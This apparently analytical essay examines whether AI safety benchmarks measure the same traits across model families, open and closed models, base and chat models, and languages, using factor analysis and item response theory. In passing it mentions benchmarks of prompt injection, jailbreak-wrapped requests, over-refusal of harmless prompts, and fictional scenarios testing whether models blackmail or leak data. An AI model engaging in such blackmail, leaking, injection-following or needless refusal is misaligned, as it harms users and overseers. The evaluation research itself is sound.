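# Testing whether AI safety benchmarks measure the same things across model families, model types and languages

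## What measurement invariance is and why a safety average depends on it

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring a language model's replies. Many prompts ask for help with something dangerous, and a model earns credit by declining. Others test for false claims, biased answers or leaks of private data. Evaluators usually run several benchmarks as a suite and publish one number per model. HELM Safety, a public suite, covers five benchmarks and reports a single normalised mean. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) note in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that readers commonly take that mean as a measurement of model safety.

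Measurement invariance is the property that makes such numbers comparable between groups of models. A test has it when models with the same level of the underlying trait produce the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Models can be grouped by family (a developer's line of related models, such as Qwen or Llama) or by whether they are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, or closed. They can also be divided into base models, which have only learned to continue text, and chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. The groups can also be the same set of models answering in different languages.

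Suppose the models in group A average 75 out of 100 on a safety suite and those in group B average 77.5. The gap may be a real group difference, meaning that B's models have more of the trait being measured, such as strictness in refusing harmful requests. It may instead be a measurement difference, meaning that the groups are equally strict but one benchmark is easier for B's models, perhaps because their developer happened to train them on prompts with similar wording. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right.

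In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of research on surveys, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) warn that without invariance, groups may score the same when they truly differ, or differently when they don't. They also distinguish invariance from equal scores, since an invariant test can show large gaps between groups, and those gaps are then meaningful. Stewart and colleagues apply the same distinction to safety benchmarks, where an overall difference in safety between two developers' models does not by itself show that the test works differently for them.

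### How a trait turns into a score

Separating the two explanations takes a model of how scores arise. The simplest is the linear factor model:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The score is an indicator, here usually one model's result on one benchmark. Researchers can't observe the trait, or factor, directly, so they infer it from the pattern of scores across several indicators. The trait has no natural unit, so they commonly set its mean to zero and its standard deviation to one in one group. The intercept is then the expected score for a model whose trait level is zero, and the loading is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error term covers everything else that affects the score, including random variation and factors specific to that benchmark.

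Averaging over the models in a group removes the error term, since errors average out to zero, and leaves

group's mean score = group's intercept + group's loading × group's mean trait

A leaderboard reader wants to know the level of the trait, but the published average also depends on the intercept and the loading. A gap between two groups' averages comes from the trait alone only when the intercept and the loading are the same in both groups.

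Item response theory (IRT) applies the same thinking to single prompts, where the outcome is a pass or a fail. In its two-parameter form,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (trait − difficulty)))

In item response theory (IRT), an item's difficulty is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of passing it, and its discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with the trait. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination to the loading. With a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model at trait level 1 passes about 73 per cent of the time; if the difficulty is 1, the same model passes half the time. Stewart and colleagues fitted IRT models to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using the answers of 81 language models to 398 prompts and counting a pass only when two automated judges both gave a perfect safety score. An item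 that is harder for one group than for another at the same trait level shows differential item functioning, which is non-invariance in a single prompt.

Both equations simplify by assuming a single trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. The same logic applies with several factors, with one loading for each, but assuming a single trait can mislead. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that apparent bias in an item often comes from a trait the analyst has left out. If two groups are equally strict in refusing but differ in truthfulness, and a benchmark draws on both traits, an analysis that includes only strictness will find an unexplained gap on that benchmark.

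### The definition and its levels

The general definition, which Meredith took from earlier work by Mellenbergh, is short:

P(X | trait, group) = P(X | trait)

Here X stands for the scores. Under this definition, once we know a model's trait level, knowing its group doesn't help us predict its scores. For example, if we knew exactly how strict a model was, learning who built it would not improve our prediction of its benchmark results. The trait itself can still be far higher in one group than in the other.

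Invariance depends on how the groups are drawn. Meredith pointed out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is split by age. By the same reasoning, evidence that a suite measures open and closed models in the same way would not show that it does so for closed models from two different developers.

Checking whether whole distributions are equal is impractical, so researchers test a series of narrower conditions. They add one set of equality constraints at a time and see whether the statistical model fits the data noticeably worse.

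| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators belong to which factors | No quantities yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait varies with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels as well |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | The same, and chances of clearing a cut-off |

Configural invariance fails when a benchmark measures different things in different groups. For example, scores on a benchmark of harmful requests might reflect refusal in one group and inability to follow instructions in the other. When configural invariance holds, the same indicators measure the same factors, but a one-unit increase in the trait may still change the score by a different number of points in each group.

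Under metric invariance, the unit of measurement is the same size in every group. A researcher could then test whether strictness rises with model size as fast among Qwen models as among Llama models, because a slope depends on differences in the trait and a constant shift in scores doesn't change it. Leitgöb and colleagues specify that the slopes must be unstandardised. Group means still can't be compared.

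Scalar invariance also requires groups to share the same starting point. Only then can we compare the groups' average scores, as leaderboard readers do. Two models with the same level of the trait then have the same expected score regardless of group, and the difference between two groups' average scores equals the loading times the difference in their average trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) formally requires scalar invariance for interpreting a gap between groups' scores as a gap in the trait. For ordered ratings, such as a judge's marks on a five-point scale, the equivalent requirement is that the thresholds between one mark and the next are the same across groups.

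### A worked example

Suppose four benchmarks each have a loading of 10 points in both groups, and every model in both groups has a trait level of zero. The expected scores are then the intercepts. On benchmark 3, the intercept is 10 points higher in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Benchmark 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark 3 | 60 | 70 |
| Benchmark 4 | 90 | 90 |
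| Plain average | 75 | 77.5 |

Group B averages 2.5 points higher (10 divided by 4), although all the models in both groups are equally strict. Testing more models would narrow the confidence interval around the 2.5 points without moving the estimate towards zero. The gap also depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. Without benchmark 3, both groups would average 80, while adding six benchmarks that behave alike in both groups to the original four would shrink the gap to 1 point. If the trait were a quarter of a unit higher in group A, each of its four scores would rise by 2.5 points and both groups would average 77.5, even though group A would be stricter.

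In the example, the benchmark that behaves differently is easy to identify because the other three agree. If B's intercepts had been 10 points higher on all four, its scores would have been identical to those of a group whose trait is one unit higher, and no statistical method could have distinguished the two cases. Researchers therefore have to assume that certain benchmarks, called anchors, behave alike in both groups. Support for that assumption has to come from outside the averages, for instance from knowledge of how developers trained the models.

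Unequal loadings create a bias that changes with the trait level, so no fixed correction can remove it. Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of 70 in both groups, but one unit of the trait raises the score by 10 points in group A and by 2 in group B. At trait level zero, both groups score 70. One unit higher, A's models score 80 and B's score 72; one unit lower, A's score 60 and B's score 68. A therefore scores 8 points above B at one level and 8 points below it at the other, although the two groups have the same trait level each time. Comparisons of progress would also be misleading, because new safety training that raised the trait by one unit in both groups would look five times as effective in A.

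A gap in loadings like this can arise simply because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Under the IRT model, the curve flattens near the top, so a small gain in the trait raises the score only about a quarter as much when the pass rate is 93 per cent as when it is 50 per cent. Three of the four HELM Safety datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered for measuring refusal have mean pass rates between 92 and 94 per cent. If one group of models scores near the ceiling and another scores well below it, a linear factor model can show unequal loadings even if every prompt has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups.

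### When equal averages are not enough

A fair comparison may also need equal error variances, depending on its purpose. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance, which includes this requirement, as necessary for comparing tests taken in different countries. Leitgöb and colleagues argue that it has no direct effect on comparisons of means or associations, and report that most applied studies do not check it. They are right about group averages, because errors average out.

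Larger errors in one group do matter for selection. Meredith objected that people with the same qualifications would then have different chances of being chosen. Suppose a buyer accepts only models that average 90 or more, and two models from different families have trait levels that predict an average of 85. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points in one family, its model has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being accepted. If the standard deviation is 10 points in the other family, the chance is about 31 in 100.

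Comparing two individual models is harder still. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers a practitioner who sees a score and has to infer the trait. A single score contains error, so the best estimate of the trait lies between the value implied by the score and the group average. Two individuals with identical total scores therefore have different expected trait levels if their groups have different average traits, even under full scalar invariance. Their expected trait levels also differ, at most score levels, if the test is more reliable in one group. Sočan measures reliability by omega, the share of variance in the total score that the factor explains. If omega is 0.8 in both groups and their mean traits are one standard deviation apart, individuals with equal scores have expected traits 0.2 standard deviations apart. This difference shrinks as omega approaches 1, so it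 may be minor for long and reliable suites. Even so, a finding of scalar invariance between two families would support comparing the families more readily than comparing any pair of models.

### From human tests to language models

The problem is much older than language models. Meredith presented his definitions in a 1993 presidential address to the Psychometric Society, which he opened with the scores of 86 women and 71 men on twelve cognitive tests. Three common factors described the data well only if some tests were allowed a sex difference that the factors did not explain (a gap in intercepts, in the terms used here). One of these tests measured general information, and he thought the difference there almost certainly came from the men's longer education.

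Cross-cultural research had the same problem with translated questionnaires. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) used both methods to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. Large international surveys later made such checks more common, but exact invariance rarely holds in them, and some researchers think the standard is too strict. Welzel's index of values fails the test across countries, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites him as rejecting the standard.

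Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, first posted in 2025 with "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" in its title, that invariance cannot be assumed even between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over questions, a gain of 10 percentage points in law offsets a loss of about 58 in chemistry. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further on selected data) until it does better on law, but they say it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased. If a single trait determined scores in both subjects in the same way in every model, the weights would hardly affect the expected ranking. Fine-tuning breaks that link, and both the degree and the data used differ between models. They accept leaderboards as rankings but object to treating benchmarks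 as measurements.

This argument is based on how developers build models, whereas the paper's own data compare a model with people. Sühr and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times and compared the loadings with published ones from 470 people. An item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among the people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so the trait accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance in the people's answers and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found substantially different loadings between people and models. Neither study estimates how much loadings or intercepts differ between two model families, and none of this evidence, including the MMLU example, comes from a safety benchmark.

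The argument needs care when applied to safety, because fine-tuning plays a different role there. Extra training on law is unlikely to create intelligence, but models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, so a higher score afterwards may well reflect a higher level of the trait. Under the factor model, safety training that raises the trait should raise scores on all the refusal benchmarks, in proportion to their loadings. If a developer has instead trained a model on prompts like those in one benchmark, the score on that benchmark will rise while the others stay the same, as with benchmark 3 in the example.

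## The factor structure found so far and how to state it as a testable model

To test invariance, researchers first specify which benchmarks measure which factor, then check whether this holds in each group. The most detailed structure found so far for safety benchmarks is the three-factor solution of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The researchers sent 5,255 prompts to 192 chat models, collected one reply to each, and scored it by the method the benchmark's developers prescribe. They dropped prompts that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. The factor analysis covers only the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining benchmark prompt.

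The researchers first fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, turning each AI model's passes and fails into one estimate of its trait level on that benchmark. This gave a table of 134 models by eight estimates. They then looked for a small number of factors that would reproduce the correlations between the eight columns. In this exploratory analysis, every benchmark could load on every factor, and the factors could correlate with each other. The researchers named the factors afterwards from the pattern of loadings.

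The first-stage estimates can be unreliable with so few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT methods were made. Human tests usually have thousands of respondents, but here the prompts far outnumber the models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and fitted each half separately, the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values, raised this to 68 per cent, and they used priors throughout. Some error remains in the eight columns, but it should weaken the correlations between benchmarks rather than create them.

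One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. Because every extra factor raises this percentage, the researchers used three other criteria to decide how many to keep.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations implied by a model miss the observed ones, for each degree of freedom:

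RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)) )

Here χ² is the factor model's total misfit and N is the number of language models. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. A correct model has a χ² of about df on average, so its RMSEA is close to zero, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.06 a close fit. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32. With 134 language models and 20 degrees of freedom, that corresponds to a χ² of about 290, compared with about 20 for a correct model.

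The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no benchmark is related to any other:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df for the model) / (χ² − df for the baseline)

The three-factor model had a CFI of 0.97, which means that it removed 97 per cent of the baseline model's excess misfit. The two-factor model had a CFI of 0.88, below the usual threshold of 0.95.

Parallel analysis compares the observed factors with those that chance alone would produce. Even unrelated benchmarks correlate slightly by chance in a finite sample, and these correlations produce a weak factor. A factor's eigenvalue measures its strength. In a principal component analysis, the eigenvalue is the variance along one direction, in units of one benchmark's variance. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random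 eigenvalues at the same rank. With 1,000 random datasets, the third factor passed this test and the fourth did not.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that these criteria disagree in places. A version of parallel analysis based on principal components kept two factors instead of three. RMSEA improved with every added factor but never reached a close fit, which they attribute to having only eight indicators. They also fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly to the prompts. Two dimensions were best by BIC, which penalises extra parameters, but predictions for held-out models kept improving, by 14,718 log-likelihood units for the second dimension, 6,794 for the third and 2,286 for the fourth. They firmly conclude that the suite has at least two dimensions, and they use the third to describe further structure. The third factor adds a modest 8 percentage points of explained variance,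 which across eight benchmarks is about two thirds of one benchmark's variance.

Refusal strictness is the factor with the most benchmarks. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests whether refusals survive changes of style) load on it in one direction, and OR-Bench-Hard loads in the other. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and it gives credit for answering them. Estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. A plain average of these three benchmarks therefore cancels part of what they measure. Their average pairwise correlation is −0.18 as scored and 0.78 once OR-Bench-Hard is reversed.

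TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52, define a truthfulness factor that is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58, define a contextual harm factor that correlates with refusal strictness (0.65).

In a summary for general readers, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that the factor names summarise loading patterns and need more validation. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model ought to refuse, yet it is grouped with TruthfulQA and apart from the other refusal benchmarks. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the suite scored by a program that checks replies for set strings of words. The contextual harm factor may therefore partly reflect how models phrase their replies. If one developer's models refuse in unusual wording, they could lose points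 on both benchmarks without being any less strict. The study does not distinguish this explanation from a real trait.

### What other suites show

A different set of benchmarks produced no factors. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can label stored records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The audit covered up to 22 models, but only 18 completed all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and only five were tested on AgentDojo.

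The benchmarks ranked those 18 models very differently, with a median correlation between benchmarks of 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) but was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge (0.04). Noise from the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these differences, since the two halves of each benchmark agreed closely.

Wang and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on five measures: the three safety scores and two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. The first component explained 48.7 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 2.4 out of a total of 5. In an analysis of ranks, which gives less weight to extreme scores, it explained 40.8 per cent, an eigenvalue of about 2.0. In random data of the same size, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2.18 about one time in twenty, even though the true eigenvalues are all 1. Parallel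 analysis of the ranks so kept no factor, and the researchers make no claim about latent traits.

Their early results show how easily a small sample can suggest a structure that a larger one does not support. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative.

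The audit doesn't refute the three-factor solution, because a common factor needs at least two indicators of the same trait, and the three agent benchmarks with enough models measure different behaviours by design. When Wang and colleagues compared two tests of the same behaviour, the results agreed. After adjusting for knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they wrapped in jailbreaks (wording meant to defeat a model's safeguards). The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result is consistent with a refusal factor that extends to agents. A suite that mixes refusal with resistance to hidden instructions would need more factors than the three found so far.

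Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) raises the separate problem that prompts within one benchmark can track different abilities. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from ten safety benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks, but the analysis did not use these labels. It recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, every time Ai2 ran it.

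Most of the safety benchmarks aligned with the safety dimension. WildJailbreak's correlation with it was 0.90 in absolute value; the published figures are negative because the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary. But 250 of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts are harmless requests, included to catch models that refuse too much, and results on these correlated more with general reasoning. Results on HarmBench's standard and contextual requests correlated more with safety, while results on its requests for copyrighted text correlated more with reasoning. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and only 0.06 in absolute value with safety.

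Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat answering harmless requests, which OR-Bench-Hard tests, as the opposite of strictness, whereas Ai2 finds that it correlates with reasoning. Both can be right, because a model may refuse a harmless request either because it is strict or because it misreads the request. The eight-benchmark suite has no reasoning tests, so its factor analysis could not have separated the two causes. A difference in reasoning between groups could then appear as an intercept gap on OR-Bench-Hard, which is the omitted-trait bias Meredith described.

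Ai2's results are also limited because all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and, as Ai2 warns, another mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. But the finding about HarmBench has independent support. Stewart and colleagues tested how well their IRT models of its prompts predicted held-out answers, using log-loss, where lower is better. Their best one-dimensional model scored 0.322. A model with separate factors for standard, contextual and copyright requests scored 0.258, and one with seven factors for types of harm scored only slightly better, at 0.255.

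A good fit from a single-trait model is weak evidence against this. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted one trait to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and recovered the ranking by plain safety score with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But a single trait estimated from all the prompts will follow the average over those prompts even when the benchmark mixes several traits. They did not try to put the six benchmarks on one scale. They regard validation across safety benchmarks as ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

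### Why a pooled sample can mislead

All these analyses pool models from many developers. A structure found in a pooled sample may not exist in any of the groups that make it up.

Take two groups of equal size and two benchmarks. Inside each group the benchmarks are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The first group averages −1 on both benchmarks and the second averages +1 on both. In the pooled sample, the differences between the groups add to the variance and to the covariance:

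pooled variance = 1 within groups + 1 between groups = 2

pooled covariance = 0 within groups + 1 between groups = 1

pooled correlation = 1 / 2 = 0.5

A model's score on one benchmark now helps predict its score on the other, but only because it helps predict the model's group. Within a group, one score doesn't help predict the other.

Pooling the two groups would produce a well-fitting factor from eight such benchmarks, even though neither group has a common factor on its own. Every pair would correlate at 0.5 in the pooled sample, and a single factor with standardised loadings of about 0.71 would reproduce these correlations exactly. It would explain half the variance, slightly more than the one-factor model did in the real data. In a large sample, its RMSEA would be near 0 and its CFI near 1, and parallel analysis would retain it.

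Pooling can also reverse a relationship. Suppose the two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 inside each group, but one group averages −1 on the first and +1 on the second, while the other group has the opposite averages. The pooled covariance is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the pooled correlation is −0.25. The negative correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the other refusal benchmarks could in principle arise this way. Some developers might train cautious models and others permissive ones, while each developer's better models refuse harmful requests more often and also answer harmless ones more often. The pooled correlations are equally consistent with this explanation and with a trade-off inside every family.

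Wang and colleagues provide a real example, although it compares knowledge with safety rather than two safety benchmarks. They measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.16 with scores on the knowledge tests. The correlation was 0.71 among five Anthropic models and 0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. The individual figures deserve little weight because the groups are tiny. Four models, for example, would fall into exactly opposite orders on the two measures by chance once in 24 times. Still, the pooled correlation is far from the correlation for any of these four developers.

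The three-factor study has not been broken down in this way. Its 192 models include 36 from Qwen, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI, so the larger families count for more in the pooled correlations. It also covers only chat models, so it doesn't show what structure base models have. If loadings and intercepts are equal across families, the pooled analysis has found the right loadings, because any differences between families then come from the same factors. An invariance test has to establish that equality.

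### The three-factor solution as a model to test

A confirmatory factor analysis states in advance which loadings are zero, so the data can contradict it. The simplest version of the three-factor solution gives each benchmark one factor:

| Indicator | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor | Expected loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness | Positive |
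| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | Refusal strictness | Positive |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness | Positive |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness | Negative |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text similarity | Truthfulness | Positive |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness | Positive |
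| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm | Positive |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm in context | String match | Contextual harm | Positive |

In each group, every benchmark's score follows the linear factor model, with the factor listed for it in the table as its trait and zero loadings on the other factors. The three factors can correlate, but the errors are uncorrelated. The configural model lets the remaining parameters differ between groups.

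The scores can be trait estimates from IRT, as in the original study, but the analyst must then fit each benchmark's item parameters to all groups together. Fitting them separately would normally set every group's mean to zero and erase the mean differences that a test of scalar invariance relies on.

This model is much stricter than the one that reached a CFI of 0.97. Eight benchmarks have 36 variances and covariances. The confirmatory model has 19 parameters (eight loadings, eight error variances and three factor correlations), which leaves 17 degrees of freedom in each group. The exploratory model had ten more parameters and only 7 degrees of freedom. The confirmatory model will therefore fit less well, probably on the correlation between AHB and TruthfulQA, which was published as −0.56. Under the model, this correlation should equal the product of the two benchmarks' standardised loadings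 and the correlation between their factors. With a factor correlation of 0.01, that product is practically zero. A new fit could make the factor correlation negative, but that value would also have to fit Do-Not-Answer's correlations. Analysts will probably need to let TruthfulQA load on refusal strictness too, and should decide this on the pooled data before they compare groups.

The two smaller factors have too few indicators. For truthfulness, the correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer fixes only the product of their loadings. Both could be 0.72, or one could be 0.60 and the other 0.87. Correlations with the other benchmarks could distinguish these cases only if truthfulness is related to another factor, and it is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Intercepts are similarly ambiguous. If one group scores higher on Do-Not-Answer than its TruthfulQA results predict,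 the two scores can't show which benchmark works differently in that group. A third truthfulness benchmark would help with both problems. For contextual harm, researchers could also rescore the AdvBench replies with an LLM judge. If AdvBench then loaded on refusal strictness instead, the separate factor would have been largely due to string matching.

Because the evidence for a third factor is mixed, the obvious alternative is a two-factor model that merges contextual harm with refusal strictness. It has two fewer parameters, so analysts can compare the two models directly within each group. Refusal strictness is the factor most ready for testing because its four indicators leave 2 degrees of freedom even when analysed alone, and three of them measure refusal of harmful requests without relying on string matching.

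## Choosing the groups and the sample of models

An invariance test needs scores from at least two groups, and the kind of group determines how to arrange and analyse the data. Open and closed models form separate samples. A base model and the chat model made from it form a matched pair. If the groups are languages, the same models can answer in each one, so a single sample can provide all the scores.

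### Three designs

To compare open and closed models, the analyst uses one table per group, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analysis assumes that all rows are independent, both within and between tables. Comparisons of families such as Qwen and Llama use the same design.

In the comparison of base and chat models, each row of the data holds one pair in 16 columns, with eight scores for the base model and eight for its chat version. The two models share an architecture and most of their training data, so if the base model scores higher on a benchmark than its trait level predicts, the chat version may too. Pairing removes differences in architecture and early training, but each base model should appear only once. The 192 models tested by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include two chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one from Meta and one from Nous Research. Pairing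 both with the base model would count its scores twice, so a study needs a rule for choosing one, such as always using the original developer's version.

When comparing languages, each row is one model, with eight columns per language. The design is like giving the same children the same test at ages 10 and 12 to see whether the test worked the same way both times. If a model's training data resembled HarmBench, its HarmBench score will probably be higher than its strictness predicts in both English and French. The analyst should therefore allow the errors for the two HarmBench scores to correlate. Otherwise, the factor model can explain the link between them only through the traits, and models will seem more consistent in strictness across languages than they are.

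Repeated measurement also makes differences more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of σ in each language and a correlation of r between the two, then with n models

standard error of the difference in averages = σ × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in mean score between two separate groups of 50 models has a standard error of 2 points, because r is zero. If the same 50 models answer in two languages and their scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. An analyst who treated these as 100 separate models would use the larger figure and could miss real differences between the languages. The same mistake would make estimates of anything the languages share, such as a common loading, look more precise than they are.

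### What the sample represents

Researchers don't draw language models at random from a complete list. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that adding more of the available models to an analysis doesn't make them representative of a population that keeps changing. A finding of invariance applies to models like those in the sample, which can be a narrow set. Ai2 used only open-weight models, so its data cannot show whether safety benchmarks work differently for closed ones. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used only the top instruction-tuned models under 20 billion parameters from a public leaderboard.

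Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used chat models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. The sample covers 36 developers and open models from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, but it includes only the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, mini and nano. It also includes Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to classify content as safe or unsafe rather than to hold conversations. The researchers caution that they calibrated their item parameters on this set of models and that future models will need their own calibration.

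They don't label the models as open or closed, so the split has to come from the models' names. At least 33 of the 192 belong to the four families they describe as proprietary: 15 OpenAI models (excluding the two open gpt-oss models), 9 Gemini, 6 Claude and 3 Grok. Other developers, including Amazon and Inflection, also offer models only through an API, and Qwen and Mistral sell some models that way while releasing the weights of others. Some hosted models are hard to classify because their names may be commercial labels for open models. A reasonable estimate is 50 to 70 closed models and 120 to 140 open ones.

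Missing data can change this balance. Only 169 of the 192 models had responses on all eight benchmarks. The 23 that dropped out include 7 of the 33 from the four proprietary families (21 per cent) and 16 of the other 159 (10 per cent). Three of the six Claude models dropped out. The difference could be chance, but losses like these can bias a comparison. For example, if a company's filter blocks a harmful request and returns no text, discarding the empty reply discards a refusal. A further 35 models dropped out of the factor analysis because a judge failed to score at least one of their replies. Excluding a whole model over one unscored reply discards a lot of data when there are so few models, and IRT can estimate a trait from incomplete answers.

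The way evaluators collect scores can also create an apparent group difference. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two evaluation procedures. If evaluators in a safety study took scores for open models from one source and scores for closed models from another, they could not separate such a shift from a difference between the groups.

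### Models that are not independent

Many models are built from other models. Developers can fine-tune a model, merge several by combining their weights, or distil one by training another on its outputs. Sorting models by developer can hide these links. Besides Meta's 11 models, the safety study includes five from DeepSeek, Nous Research and NVIDIA with "llama" in their names. Whether these belong with Llama depends on the research question. They share Llama's early training, but other companies did the later training, which probably has more influence on refusals.

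Some entries in the sample are nearly the same model, such as gpt-4o-mini and a dated version of it. In a separate check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same prompts repeatedly to 16 API endpoints. Two endpoints' answers disagreed with each other on 8.0 to 9.4 per cent of prompts, while each endpoint's answers disagreed with its own earlier ones on 10.0 to 10.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that both endpoints probably use the same weights.

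The study also has evidence of milder dependence. Among the 134 models in the factor analysis, 41 pairs had trait levels so close that a 40-item test could not separate them on any benchmark. Both models came from the same developer in 24 of these pairs (59 per cent), compared with about 7 per cent of pairs in the full set of 192 models. Models from the same developer are evidently much more alike than models in general.

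A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the cost:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two models from the same developer, and m is the average number of models from a randomly chosen model's developer. For the 192 models, m is 14.7, mainly because 36 of them come from Qwen. The study did not estimate r, but if it were 0.2, the 192 models would carry about as much information about an overall average as 51 independent ones. The 33 models from the four proprietary families would carry about as much as 11. The formula applies to averages, and the correlation may affect loadings less, but the usual standard errors will be too small whenever an analysis treats related models as independent.

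Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same models repeatedly can reduce noise in their scores but doesn't add independent respondents. Reducing noise is still worthwhile for some benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again, the endpoints' results changed on a median of 2.8 per cent of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25 per cent of TruthfulQA prompts.

Analysts can remove duplicates and keep one model per size and generation from each developer. They can also leave out each developer in turn to see whether the result depends on one of them. Owner-disjoint testing similarly keeps all of one owner's models out of the data used for fitting. Analysts can calculate standard errors by resampling whole developers instead of single models, but this is unreliable with only four developers of closed models. A fifth developer would help more than another ten models from the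 same four. Google and OpenAI are especially useful because each has both open and closed models in the sample. If a benchmark works differently for Gemini and Gemma, Google's open family, the cause can't be a difference between developers.

### How many models the test needs

The eight intercepts bring the three-factor model with no cross-loadings to 27 parameters in each group:

| Parameter | Number per group |
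|---|---|
| Loadings | 8 |
| Residual (error) variances | 8 |
| Factor correlations | 3 |
| Intercepts | 8 |
| Total | 27 |

In this count, each factor has a mean of zero and a variance of one in every group, as in the configural model. Two groups therefore need 54 parameters. Holding loadings and intercepts equal across the groups reduces the total to 44, even though it frees the second group's factor means and variances. But the analyst has to fit the larger model first.

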